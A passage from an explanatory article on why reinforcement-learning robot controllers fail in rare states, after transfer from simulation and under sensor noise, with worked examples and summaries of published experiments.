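The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for Hopper and Walker2D at similar returns, but increased it by more than half for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that ordinary PPO is stable where the critic's predictions correlate with the actual returns. This correlation was 0.74 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Walker2D, which fits their explanation. But it was almost the same for Ant (0.49) and Hopper (0.50), and the penalty helped Hopper far more. Whatever the cause of the instability, 60 million steps of ordinary training had not removed it.

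One possible reason is that each training update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network should improve the return fastest. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that on some control problems, the return as a function of the network's parameters is jagged at every scale. In such places no direction reliably improves the return, so more updates of the same kind have no gradient to follow.

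### Common mistakes in training

Ordinary errors in setting up the training leave some policies unfinished. Nikanjam and colleagues reviewed 761 questions and problem reports that developers had posted online and found 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had met. Missing exploration, in which the program tries only the actions it currently rates best, was among the most familiar. Of those surveyed, 89% had met it, and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix.

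In one posted example, a program learning to balance the pole in Cart-Pole always took the action with the highest estimated value, and its score stopped improving while still low. The accepted fix was to take a random action with probability 2^(−e/30), where e is the episode number. This probability is 50% at episode 30, about 10% at episode 100 and less than 0.1% at episode 300. Such a schedule may suit a task that a program learns within a few hundred episodes. But in a longer run, the program would have practically stopped trying alternatives by the time it met a situation that first appears at episode 10,000.

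Thomas and colleagues later analysed 2,787 posts and listed 48 fault types, several of which affect how well a policy knows uncommon states:

- Training stops after too few episodes.
- Every episode starts from the same state, so the policy hardly explores the states around it.
- Exploration falls off too fast, or its final level is too low for the policy to meet anything new.
- The replay buffer is too small or contains too little of some part of the task.

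Both lists probably underrate errors of this last sort. Developers post a question when they notice that something is wrong, usually because the score stays low. If a program reaches a high score and fails once in 100,000 episodes, they have no reason to ask. The survey was also small, since Nikanjam and colleagues wrote to 210 people and 9% replied.

### The arithmetic of rare states

A policy can be free of these mistakes, and stable from one update to the next, but still fail in states it has rarely visited. Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 episodes, and training lasts 300,000 episodes. On average the policy meets it three times. The probability that it never does is

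(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

and the probability that it meets the situation at most once is about 20%. Even three encounters may teach the policy little, since a learner that works by trial and error has to try the wrong actions as well as the right one.

Failures in a rare state barely change the average score, so they don't show up on a learning curve. If the state occurs in one of every 100,000 episodes and failing there lowers the return by 1,000, the average falls by 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. If returns from ordinary episodes have a standard deviation of about 50, a learning curve that averages 100 episodes per point has a random error of about 5, which is 500 times as large as the drop.

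The network is trained on the same averages that people use to monitor it, so the difficulty affects training too. If each update uses 1,000 episodes, about 99% of updates don't include the situation and so provide no correction for it. In the remaining 1%, a single failure lowers the batch's average return by 1, a hundred times its true effect of 0.01, so the correction is exaggerated. Over the whole run, three encounters give an estimate of the situation's effect with a relative error of about 1/√3, or 58%. Reducing this error to 10% takes 100 encounters, and therefore 10 million episodes. Researchers in automated driving call this problem the curse of rarity. As driving improves, a smaller share of the recorded kilometres contains anything dangerous to learn from.

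A larger penalty for falling can change which behaviour has the best average score, although it does not make the rare situation more frequent in training. Suppose a faster gait earns 0.1 more in every ordinary episode but makes the robot fall in the rare situation. The gain of 0.1 is ten times the average loss of 0.01 from falls, so even a perfectly trained policy would use the faster gait. A penalty above 10,000 would make the slower gait better on average. But the penalty has no effect on training if the situation never occurs, and a single occurrence would cause a very large update to the policy.

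A machine in use can meet many different rare events, which together are much more common than any one of them. If 1,000 distinct situations each occur in one of every 100,000 episodes, about 1% of episodes will include one of them. After 300,000 training episodes, the policy will never have encountered about 50 of these situations, and one later episode in 2,000 will include one of those 50.

A controller does not always fail in situations missing from its training, because a neural network often responds sensibly to states that resemble familiar ones. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid round obstacles in one arrangement may avoid them in another. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for up to 300,000 episodes to stand, and it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

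### How policies forget their failures

The frequency of many dangerous states depends on the policy as well as the outside world. As the balancing robot gets better, its data contain fewer large leans.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe what can follow. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which take the action with the highest estimated value. The cycle runs like this:

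1. The network fails often at first, and learns low values for the actions that lead to failure.
2. It starts to avoid those actions, so new failures become rare.
3. Newer steps push the old failures out of the replay buffer.
4. Training continues to adjust the network to the remaining data. All states share the same network, so these adjustments also alter its estimates for the dangerous states, and no recorded failure corrects them.
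5. The network begins to rate a dangerous action highly, fails again, and relearns the lesson.

The curse is named after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a boulder uphill forever. A program that keeps a separate table entry for each state does not have this problem, because changing one entry does not affect the others.

For example, a buffer that holds the last million steps covers 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each. Once the policy improves to one failure in 10,000 episodes, the buffer contains no failures about 61% of the time. If the buffer instead keeps every step ever recorded, failures still become a smaller share of the data, but more slowly. Suppose the first million steps include 1,000 that led to failure, or 0.1% of the data. After 100 million steps without another failure, their share is about 0.001%, and only about one in 3,000 training batches of 32 steps includes any of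 them.

Lipton and colleagues built a small game to show this effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. Positions further to the right are higher and earn more reward, but beyond 1 the player falls off and the game ends. The solution is simply to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it began moving right everywhere, so the player walked off the edge. In Cart-Pole, where a perfect policy never drops the pole, DQNs eventually failed at a constant rate.

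Adding a second network, the fear model, helped in these tests, while showing the DQN its old failures more often did not. The fear model estimates the probability that a state will lead to failure within a set number of steps. It permanently stores the states that came shortly before failures and draws half of every training batch from them, so later successes cannot dilute them. Training then lowers the DQN's value target in proportion to the estimated probability of failure. In the hill game, every network trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs.

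With a warning horizon of five steps, some Cart-Pole runs still produced many failures, because the fear model reacted too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues obtained better results with 20 steps. They also proved that the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the size of the penalty and ε is the fraction of time the best policy spends in dangerous states. This bound assumes that the fear model is accurate and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the average reward falls by at most 0.005 per step.

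A controller trained with penalties alone can still forget which actions are catastrophic. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, a person blocked every such move. After that, the program could make the move but received a penalty larger than anything it could earn in an episode. It learned to avoid the bottom most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero. The researchers found that it had to cause a catastrophe every so often to relearn how bad one was. The program used A3C, which learns only from fresh experience, so forgetting can happen without a replay buffer.

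The networks in these experiments were small, with a single layer of 128 units for the hill game and Cart-Pole. The results show that forgetting happens, but not how often it affects the much larger policies now used on robots. Engineers can prevent further forgetting by freezing the network before use, but the average score barely helps them tell whether the network had already forgotten its failures by then.

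### Would more training be enough?

Running more simulated episodes exposes a controller to some of the rare situations it would otherwise miss. A situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes appears about 300 times in 30 million episodes, compared with about 3 times in 300,000. In general, training for N episodes leaves a 37% chance of never meeting a situation with frequency 1/N, but the controller is very unlikely to miss one that is ten times as common. A hundredfold increase in training therefore lets the controller meet situations a hundred times as rare with the same probability. More training does not help with situations that the simulator cannot produce, and it adds few visits to states that a good policy avoids.

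*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared extra ordinary training with training concentrated on dangerous actions. A simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. An action counted as unsafe if, one step later, full braking could no longer stop the rover at a safe distance from every obstacle. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second and maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop.

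After 5 million steps of ordinary training, Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starts. Whenever the network proposed an unsafe action, a simple backup controller took over. While the backup drove, the network kept proposing actions, which were not carried out. The researchers simulated where each proposal would have led, gave unsafe proposals a reward of −20,000, and trained the network on the results. The backup took over in 456 runs and drove for about 71,000 steps, each of which gave one update. For comparison, they also continued the original training. They tested every version, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starts.

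| Training after the first 5 million steps | Runs with an unsafe action | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 |
| 71,000 more ordinary updates | 108 | 668 |
| 1 million more ordinary updates | 108 | 814 |
| 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 879 |
| 71,000 updates while the backup drove | 8 | 970 |

Three million ordinary updates removed 22 of the 100 unsafe runs, a change small enough to be partly chance. The 71,000 concentrated updates removed 92. The number of unsafe runs fell gradually, to 79 after 20,000 of these updates and 43 after 50,000. Phan and colleagues attribute the gain to the concentrated training data, which included more unsafe actions and more states close to the point where braking comes too late. Ordinary training started from random places, most of them far from danger.

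The experiment is a limited test of the reply. It followed only one trained network, and results vary between seeds. At the outset, a tenth of the rover's runs were unsafe, so the dangerous states were uncommon but not extremely rare. The concentrated training still left eight unsafe runs in 1,000.

A related experiment by Phan and colleagues shows that a policy needs to learn from its own unsafe choices. They used two algorithms to train controllers for a pendulum on a cart over a million steps. In one version of the training, a backup replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its unsafe choice, and safe actions then brought the episode to an end. The controllers trained on replacements produced an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, typically after about 15 steps. The result was the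 same when the replacements were random safe actions instead of the backup's. The controllers trained with penalties produced no unsafe actions in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Protecting a machine during training can therefore keep its policy from learning to avoid unsafe actions, unless the policy also trains on the actions that the protection blocked.

Concentrated training exposes the policy to the dangerous situation more often. If designers put the one-in-100,000 situation in one training episode out of 100, then 300,000 episodes contain 3,000 encounters instead of three. This deliberately biases the data and could make the policy too cautious in ordinary conditions. Designers can correct for the bias by weighting each encounter by 0.001, the ratio of the true frequency to the training frequency. The situation then has its proper effect of 0.01 on the average return, but the relative error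 of the estimate drops from 58% to about 2%. The rover's training used no such weights, yet the rover reached its target more often than before.

All this requires a way to find the dangerous situations. For the rover, a formula for braking distance was enough. Many machines have no such formula, so the natural substitute is to return to situations where the policy has already failed. Uesato and colleagues looked for remaining failures this way, restarting their humanoids from positions that had led to falls during training. For most of the five agents, this exposed a fall much sooner than random starts did. But one agent had learned to stand from every position that had once made it fall, and it still fell from others.

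## What happens when the real machine or situation differs from training?

A policy trained thoroughly for one machine can still fail on another. The balancing robot's policy, u = −0.6x, was trained on a machine whose lean grows by 10% a step without correction. Suppose the robot in use carries a tall, heavy load that makes its lean grow by 70% a step. The next lean is then 1.7x − 0.6x = 1.1x, so the lean grows by 10% a step despite the correction. The network gives the same command at each lean as it did in training. These commands are now faulty because safer ones are available, such as u = −1.2x, which would halve the lean at each step.

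If the growth factor is g, each step multiplies the lean by g − 0.6. The lean shrinks only if this loop factor is between −1 and 1, so the policy stops working once g reaches 1.6. The table shows results for 500-step episodes that start at a lean of 1 degree, with a reward of 1 for each step within the 10-degree limit.

| Growth factor | Loop factor | Lean after ten steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
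| 1.1 (training) | 0.5 | 0.001° | 500 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.03° | 500 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.35° | 500 |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0° | 500 |
| 1.61 | 1.01 | 1.1° | 231 |
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.6° | 24 |

The score is perfect at a growth factor of 1.6 and drops by more than half at 1.61, with no earlier decline to signal the failure. The lean after ten steps does show the margin shrinking. The earlier policy with k = 0.11, which also earned 500 in training, works only for growth factors up to 1.11.

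Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, therefore separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real machine. The performance gap is the difference in one policy's expected return J on the two:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

If the real growth factor is 1.5, the balancing robot has no performance gap despite the reality gap. At 1.7, the performance gap is 476 points. Reality can't be copied exactly, but a policy can still transfer if it tolerates the remaining differences.

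### What simulators get wrong

Contact between surfaces is a major source of error. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip or separate. Simulators usually replace this behavior with simpler, faster models, such as contact at single points or small springs with dampers. A gripper trained on such a model may let a real object slip. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that robot-hand policies trained with simplified contact fail to make good use of touch.

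Even a simulator with the right equations needs accurate values for mass, friction and air resistance. Some of these are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear. If the values are wrong, a policy trained in the simulator may push too hard or too gently and miss its target, as the overloaded balancing robot does.

In a typical simulator, a motor also delivers force immediately and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, don't respond to very small commands, and have play in their gears. The manufacturer's built-in software may filter or cap commands in ways that users can't inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that simulators rarely model the battery. Its voltage drops under heavy load and with age, which reduces the available motor force, so a robot can lack strength during its fastest movements.

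Differences that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. If a load raises the balancing robot's growth factor to 1.4, the loop factor is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. If a weak battery instead cuts the effect of each command to 60%, the loop factor is 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74. The robot stays up in both cases. With both the load and the weak battery, the loop factor is 1.4 − 0.36 = 1.04, and the robot falls.

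Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards a policy for whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated feet grip the floor better than real ones, training may favour a gait that depends on the extra grip, and its high score in simulation is then partly due to the error.

Engineers can shrink the gap through system identification, which means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator's parameters to match. For the balancing robot, they would find the growth factor of 1.7 and train the controller again. System identification works less well if no parameter settings reproduce the real behaviour, as when a simulator treats a soft body as rigid. Engineers can then train a second model on the differences between simulated and real movements, and use it to correct the simulator's predictions.

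### Two robots of the same build

Training on the physical machine avoids the simulator's errors, but no two machines are exactly alike. Javed and colleagues used their joystick robot to test how much these differences matter. They trained policies on six Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, MsPacman, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) for six hours each. They then evaluated every policy twice, once on the robot and joystick used in its training and once on another robot of the same design with another joystick of the same model.

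Performance fell on the second robot in all six games, most where actions needed precise timing. In Pong, the policy still had the right strategy and moved the paddle in the right direction, but a slight mismatch in execution made it consistently miss the ball by a small margin.

The robot's motors push the joystick to preset positions, roughly 7 to 12 degrees from the centre. A small difference in assembly, or in how far a joystick must tilt before it registers a direction, could create such a mismatch by changing when the game receives the command. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers swapped the robot and the joystick together. It also compared only two sets of hardware, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be between typical copies of a machine.

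These conditions were close to the mildest possible, because the design and the games were the same and no simulator was involved. A policy that moves from a simulator to a physical robot normally faces the simulator's errors as well as all the differences between copies of the robot.

### A humanoid with its feet off the ground

The machine can also stay the same while its situation changes. In July 2025, a video spread online of a humanoid robot thrashing while it hung from a crane. The robot, an H1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the whole apparatus crashed to the ground and narrowly missed nearby technicians.

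The robot belonged to REK, a company that stages robot fights. Its founder, Cix Liv, blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy controls the legs, arms and torso together, and a policy for standing or walking normally trains with the feet on the floor.

The balancing robot shows why this could cause violent movement. Suppose someone hangs it up at a lean of 4 degrees, so that its motors can no longer change the lean. The policy keeps receiving a reading of 4 degrees, so it commands −2.4 indefinitely. On a humanoid, the moving limbs would also swing the hanging body, which changes the sensor readings and can trigger further corrections.

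Liv's account fits this mechanism, but it is the operator's own explanation. Ngo reported that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

A similar clip from May 2025 shows another H1 flailing close to two people while tethered to a stand, but the cause is less certain. New Atlas, in *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, suggested that the tether, attached at the head, may have made the robot's sensors register a fall. The article also considered that the handlers might have run a program that did not work as expected. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation. Ngo places the incident in a Chinese factory, while New Atlas relays a claim that it happened at a public event.

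### Robust to which change?

Experiments in simulation can vary one condition at a time, which accidents don't allow. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests trained policies under changed conditions without further learning. In one test, policies trained to control one model of robot arm were tested on two others. Policies from all seven training methods lost between about 75% and 84% of their return, even though commands had the same format and meaning on every arm. In another test, policies trained to drive on simulated highways were tested on roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Those from six of the seven methods lost more than 80% of their return. Those from the seventh lost 58%, but they had also scored lowest in training. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs.

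A method that copes with one change may fail under another. SVEA, one of the seven methods, kept all of its performance under a mild change of weather but lost about 96% of it on the new roads. In a separate test with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded in 86% of attempts before any change, 60% after a severe change of colours, and 16% after a severe change of camera position.

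Methods designed for robustness also have limits. Gu and colleagues tested one, OMPO, on a simulated four-legged robot under varying gravity and wind, and on a one-legged hopper whose torso and foot changed length. In both cases it did significantly worse than in constant conditions, although its training had included the variation. They also added random disturbances to the observations or actions of a running robot's policy. Performance dropped faster when the disturbances appeared only in the test than when they were also present in training.

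### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a controller

One line of algebra gave the limit of 1.6 for the balancing robot, but the limit for a neural network that controls a complicated machine can't be calculated so easily. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to search for it. The paper defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which every possible run meets the safety requirement. Computing that set is impractical, so the search looks for a run that violates the requirement with parameter values as close as possible to normal, because small deviations are the most likely in practice.

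The search needs a number that says how close a run came to failure. For the balancing robot, it could be the smallest value of 10 − |x| during the run. A run that peaks at 7 degrees has a margin of 3, and one that reaches 12 degrees has a margin of −2, which counts as a breach. The search then works in two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a set of changed parameters, such as a growth factor of 1.4 with motors at 80%.
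2. The lower layer keeps these parameters fixed and runs the simulator repeatedly, looking for the run with the smallest margin.
3. The upper layer uses that margin and the distance from the normal parameters to choose its next proposals. It favours small changes that lead to a breach.

Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 proposals with 100 simulations each. In one test, a simulated car had to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The parameters they changed set how strongly the car responded to speed and steering commands. With the normal values, the car stayed within the boundaries, but with some altered values it drove erratically and crossed them.

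They also guided the search with a second measure, the similarity between the changed machine's worst run and the normal machine's worst run. For example, two proposals for the car had almost equal margins, 0.130 and 0.125, and were almost equally far from the normal values, but their similarity scores were 0.900 and 0.995. The lower score indicated that the first change had altered the car's behaviour more, so the search continued in that direction. Across six simulated systems, the search with this measure found a breach closer to the normal values in four and farther from them in two.

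For a simulated lunar lander, the search found a breach at a normalised distance of 0.02 from the normal wind, turbulence and gravity. An existing single-layer tool found no breach with the same number of simulations. Failing to find a breach is therefore weak evidence of safety. Finding one proves that the controller fails under those conditions in the simulator, but a physical test is needed to show whether the real machine fails there too.

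Learned controllers may tolerate less change than conventional ones. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier version of this work. They tried 300 random combinations of parameters for a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The learned controller breached the requirement in 55 combinations, and a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model breached it in one. The learned controllers also tended to go from safe to unsafe more abruptly.

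The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a system that regulates the level of a water tank, the conventional controller failed at a distance of 0.06 from the normal values, while the learned one failed at 0.30. In an engine's fuel control, neither kind failed in the tested range. Because each system had only one controller of each kind, these results can't separate the effect of learning from the quality of the particular controllers. Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as observations that need further study.

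### Training on many machines at once

Domain randomisation aims to make a controller more tolerant of differences between simulation and the real machine. It trains the controller on many simulated machines instead of one, with masses, friction, motor strengths or camera images drawn at random from chosen ranges. The method assumes that the real machine behaves at least roughly like one within those ranges, and that a single controller can handle them all.

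The balancing robot illustrates both assumptions. A policy u = −kx keeps it up for growth factors between k − 1 and k + 1. If training varies the growth factor between 1.1 and 1.7, only values of k between 0.7 and 2.1 work for the whole range, which rules out the original 0.6. But the policy may still fail if the real growth factor is 2, because training could produce a k of 0.8, which works only for growth factors below 1.8. Randomising the growth factor also doesn't prepare the policy for a robot that hangs from a crane, unless the designers simulate that too.

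A wider range protects against more surprises but can worsen performance on the real machine. To cover growth factors from 1.1 to 2.9, k has to lie between 1.9 and 2.1. On a robot with a factor of 1.1, the lean then switches sides at every step and shrinks by at most 20%, whereas the original policy halved it. No single k works for a range wider than 2.

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested wide randomisation on a physical robot arm. The arm had to pick up fruit, put a cup on a coaster, stack bowls and put a block in a drawer. It attempted each task 20 times under familiar conditions and 20 under conditions that had made the original policy fail, such as a drawer at a different angle. The widely randomised version used the co-training method of Shi and colleagues, which combines real demonstrations with practice in a simulator.

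The researchers' own method uses failures to narrow the randomisation. An AI model analyses videos of failed attempts to identify what went wrong first and under which conditions. A program then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies only the conditions that seem to have mattered. The policy first learns from successful simulated runs in these scenes, then trains in them with reinforcement learning.

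| Training | Success, familiar conditions | Success, failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| An hour of human demonstrations of the failed situations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Wide randomisation in simulation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Randomisation around diagnosed failures | 93.75% | 90% |

Wide randomisation nearly tripled success under the failure conditions compared with no randomisation. Randomisation around known failures did better still, succeeding in 72 of 80 attempts against 62 for wide randomisation, with the same network and amount of simulated practice. That difference is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest that the wide ranges diluted training with irrelevant situations and may have enlarged the gap between simulation and reality.

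The targeted version had an advantage because it was tested on the same kinds of failure it had trained on. It might do no better than wide randomisation on a failure that nobody has seen yet. The changes were also mainly to the layout and appearance of the scene, so the figures are weak evidence about randomising mass or friction.

Wide variation doesn't always reduce performance. In one of the tests by Gu and colleagues, a method for safely training a simulated walker achieved a higher reward with random disturbances than without them.

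### Adapting during use

Online adaptation lets the controller change its behaviour after the difference has appeared. For example, the balancing robot leans 4 degrees and commands −2.4. On the machine it trained with, the next lean would be 2 degrees, but it reads 4.4. It can work out the growth factor from these numbers:

(4.4 + 2.4) / 4 = 1.7

It then switches to u = −1.2x, and the lean halves at each step again.

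This calculation assumes that only the growth factor changed, that it stays the same long enough for the estimate to be useful, and that the readings are accurate. From a lean of 0.1 degrees, the next lean would be 0.11 degrees. If the sensor reads 0.01 instead, the robot estimates a growth factor of 0.7 and weakens its correction to u = −0.2x, which makes the lean grow by 50% a step. The robot also has to stay up while it gathers evidence. With the original policy and a growth factor of 1.7, a lean of 4 degrees passes the limit at the tenth step.

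A learned controller can adapt by continuing to train, which changes its network, or by using a memory of recent observations and actions while the network stays fixed. Javed and colleagues tried continued training on two of their games. They moved the policy to the second joystick robot after it had learned for six hours. Its performance dropped at first, then improved again as it kept learning.

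How well such learning works depends on what has changed. Wibowo and colleagues trained three algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, to reach a goal in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. A2C, like PPO, learns only from fresh experience. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one part of the system and let the algorithms keep learning for another 150. The table gives success rates over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

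| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| The view shifts by one cell in each direction | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| The obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Episodes start on another side of the grid | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| The computer rounds the network's outputs | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| The rewards change | 68% | 61% | 62% |

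DQN recovered best by far when the obstacles started to move, but came last when the view or the starting side changed. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in the last two rows. PPO was still improving when the change came, which helps explain why it could end above its earlier level.

The final success rates don't show the failures during adaptation. After the view shifted, DQN's success rate fell to 17% before it climbed back to 61%. A physical machine that adapted like this would fail most of its attempts at the low point, so it would need some other protection while it learned.

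## How much sensor noise makes a controller unsafe?

A wrong reading can lead to a faulty action even on the machine the controller was trained for. How large an error must be to cause one depends on its pattern. A small error that persists can do more harm than a large one that lasts a moment, and a controller that copes well with random errors may fail under equally small ones that all push it in the same direction.

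### Four kinds of sensor error

Random noise varies from one reading to the next and averages to zero. A sensor bias is an error that stays the same from step to step, such as the offset in a tilt sensor that has been knocked out of position. In dropout, readings go missing. A stale reading was right when the sensor took it but reaches the controller late.

With a sensor error v, the balancing robot's next lean is 0.5x − 0.6v. Under a constant error of 0.1 degrees, the robot comes to rest where

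x = 0.5x − 0.6 × 0.1, so x = −0.12

At this lean the sensor reads −0.02, and the resulting command of 0.012 exactly offsets the 10% growth of the lean. The robot stays tilted for as long as the bias lasts.

If the errors are instead random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lean keeps wandering around zero. Its variance σ² settles where

σ² = 0.25σ² + 0.36 × 0.01

This gives σ² = 0.0048, or a standard deviation of about 0.07 degrees. This is smaller than the shift of 0.12 degrees because successive random errors partly cancel. On many real sensors, each error resembles the previous one, so the errors cancel less. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors, the standard deviation of the lean rises to 0.11 degrees.

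*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, simulates dropout by setting individual readings to zero at random. If this happens when the balancing robot leans 4 degrees, the controller reads 0 and commands 0, and the lean grows to 4.4 degrees. The next good reading produces a command that halves the lean, so the lean still shrinks in the long run unless more than about 88% of readings go missing. It helps that the robot's policy is simple and that zero is a familiar reading. Many sensors rarely read zero in normal operation, so dropout can give a network an unfamiliar combination of readings, and its response is hard to predict.

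The error in a stale reading depends on how much has changed since the sensor took it. If the balancing robot's lean has since dropped from 4 to 2 degrees, its controller commands −2.4 instead of −1.2, and the robot tips slightly to the other side. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of simulated robot arms directed by a language model, measured a position error of 2.5 centimetres from old observations. The error was the same for requested delays of 0.56 and 1.5 seconds because the simulator had not stored observations from far enough back. A test's stated severity can therefore differ from the error the controller receives.

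### Why a network can react more sharply

Under the policy u = −0.6x, a sensor error of 0.1 degrees changes the command by 0.06 at every reading. A neural network can follow the same line over most of its range but be far steeper in places. Suppose a flaw left by training makes it command −2.3 at a reading of 3.9 degrees and +2.4 at 4.0 degrees. The same error can then change the command by 4.7, 78 times as much.

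A controller that chooses from a few fixed actions always has points where its output jumps from one action to another. Near a switch from "left" to "right", a tiny sensor error can reverse the command. This does little harm if both actions are about equally good there, but it can cause a failure if the switch is in the wrong place.

The effect of sensor noise also depends on how many inputs the controller has. A common simulated humanoid has 376. Suppose each input influences a command equally and is wrong by the same small amount. If every error pushes the command in the same direction, the total effect is 376 times that of a single error. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel, and the total effect is typically about 19 times (√376) that of a single error.

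In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train controllers for three simulated bodies. They then altered each sensor reading within a fixed limit, either at random or by searching for harmful errors. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Simulated body | No errors | Random errors | Most harmful errors found |
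|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors lowered the return by at most 8%, while the most harmful errors, within the same limits, lowered it by 77% to 83%.

### How jitter builds up on a humanoid

A controller's reaction to noise can also make its later sensor readings worse. *HuB* (2025), a method for teaching humanoids to balance in difficult poses, describes this cycle on the G1, a smaller robot from the maker of the H1. The G1 senses its tilt with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation and acceleration.

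1. The IMU reports a slightly wrong tilt.
2. The policy commands a correction that the robot does not need.
3. The joints jerk and the body shakes.
4. The IMU picks up this real movement along with new noise, and the policy makes another abrupt correction.

On one leg, the robot has little room for such movements before it falls. The effect of random errors also depends heavily on the policy. With k = 2, the balancing robot stays up but overcorrects at every step, and random errors of 0.1 degrees make its lean vary by about 0.46 degrees, nearly seven times as much as with k = 0.6.

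HuB trained one version of its policy without IMU noise and tested it in simulation with noise and small pushes. Over 100 episodes per pose, it succeeded 92% of the time in a horizontal one-legged pose and 93% in a high kick. The version trained with noise succeeded every time. The two versions differed much more in jitter. The commands of the version trained without noise changed 5 times as much from step to step in the first pose and 11 times as much in the second, and the supporting foot slipped about three to four times as fast.

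These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, which favoured the full method. On the physical robot, HuB succeeded in 24 of 25 trials across five poses, against 4 of 25 for an earlier method. But the two methods differ in many ways, so these trials don't show how much the noise training contributed.

### The least noise that can cause a failure

One way to measure a controller's safety margin is to find the smallest sensor error that could make it fail. Suppose the error in each reading is at most δ. The least noise is the smallest δ for which some sequence of errors takes the machine from a safe starting state to an unsafe one. If every error stays below this value, sensor noise cannot cause a failure within the period examined.

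For the balancing robot, the worst sequence is a constant error of δ degrees, because the effects of the error at each step add up. The lean approaches 1.2δ, so it can pass 10 degrees only if δ is greater than about 8.3. In a run of three steps from upright, the lean reaches only 1.05δ, so the robot fails only if δ is greater than about 9.5. A short test can therefore make the controller look more tolerant of sensor error than it is.

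For a neural network, the calculation requires a search. Krish and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, build a tree of possible runs. They express each error as a percentage of the sensor's range so that distances, angles and speeds are comparable. The search works as follows:

1. Begin with a safe state. The network's normal choice of action requires no error.
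2. For every other action, use a verification program to find the smallest error that would make the network choose it. The program checks whether any reading within a given limit produces that action, and repeated checks narrow the limit down.
3. Work out the state that each action leads to, and label it with the largest error needed at any step so far.
4. Continue from the state with the lowest label until the search reaches an unsafe state.

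The search always extends the run that needs the least error, so it would have found any run with a lower limit first. For aircraft collision avoidance, Krish and colleagues ran the search backwards, from collisions to safe starting states.

| System | Least noise found | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.63% of the input range | 385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each angle, where a failure means coming within 500 feet |
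| Cart-Pole | 1.6% | 0.8 degrees in the pole's angle, plus errors in the other three readings, where a failure means a tilt of over 12 degrees or leaving the track |
| Formation flight | 7.1% | Under 100 feet in position, where a failure means coming within 150 feet |

A simulated lunar lander needed only 0.1%, but it also crashed from many starting states without any noise.

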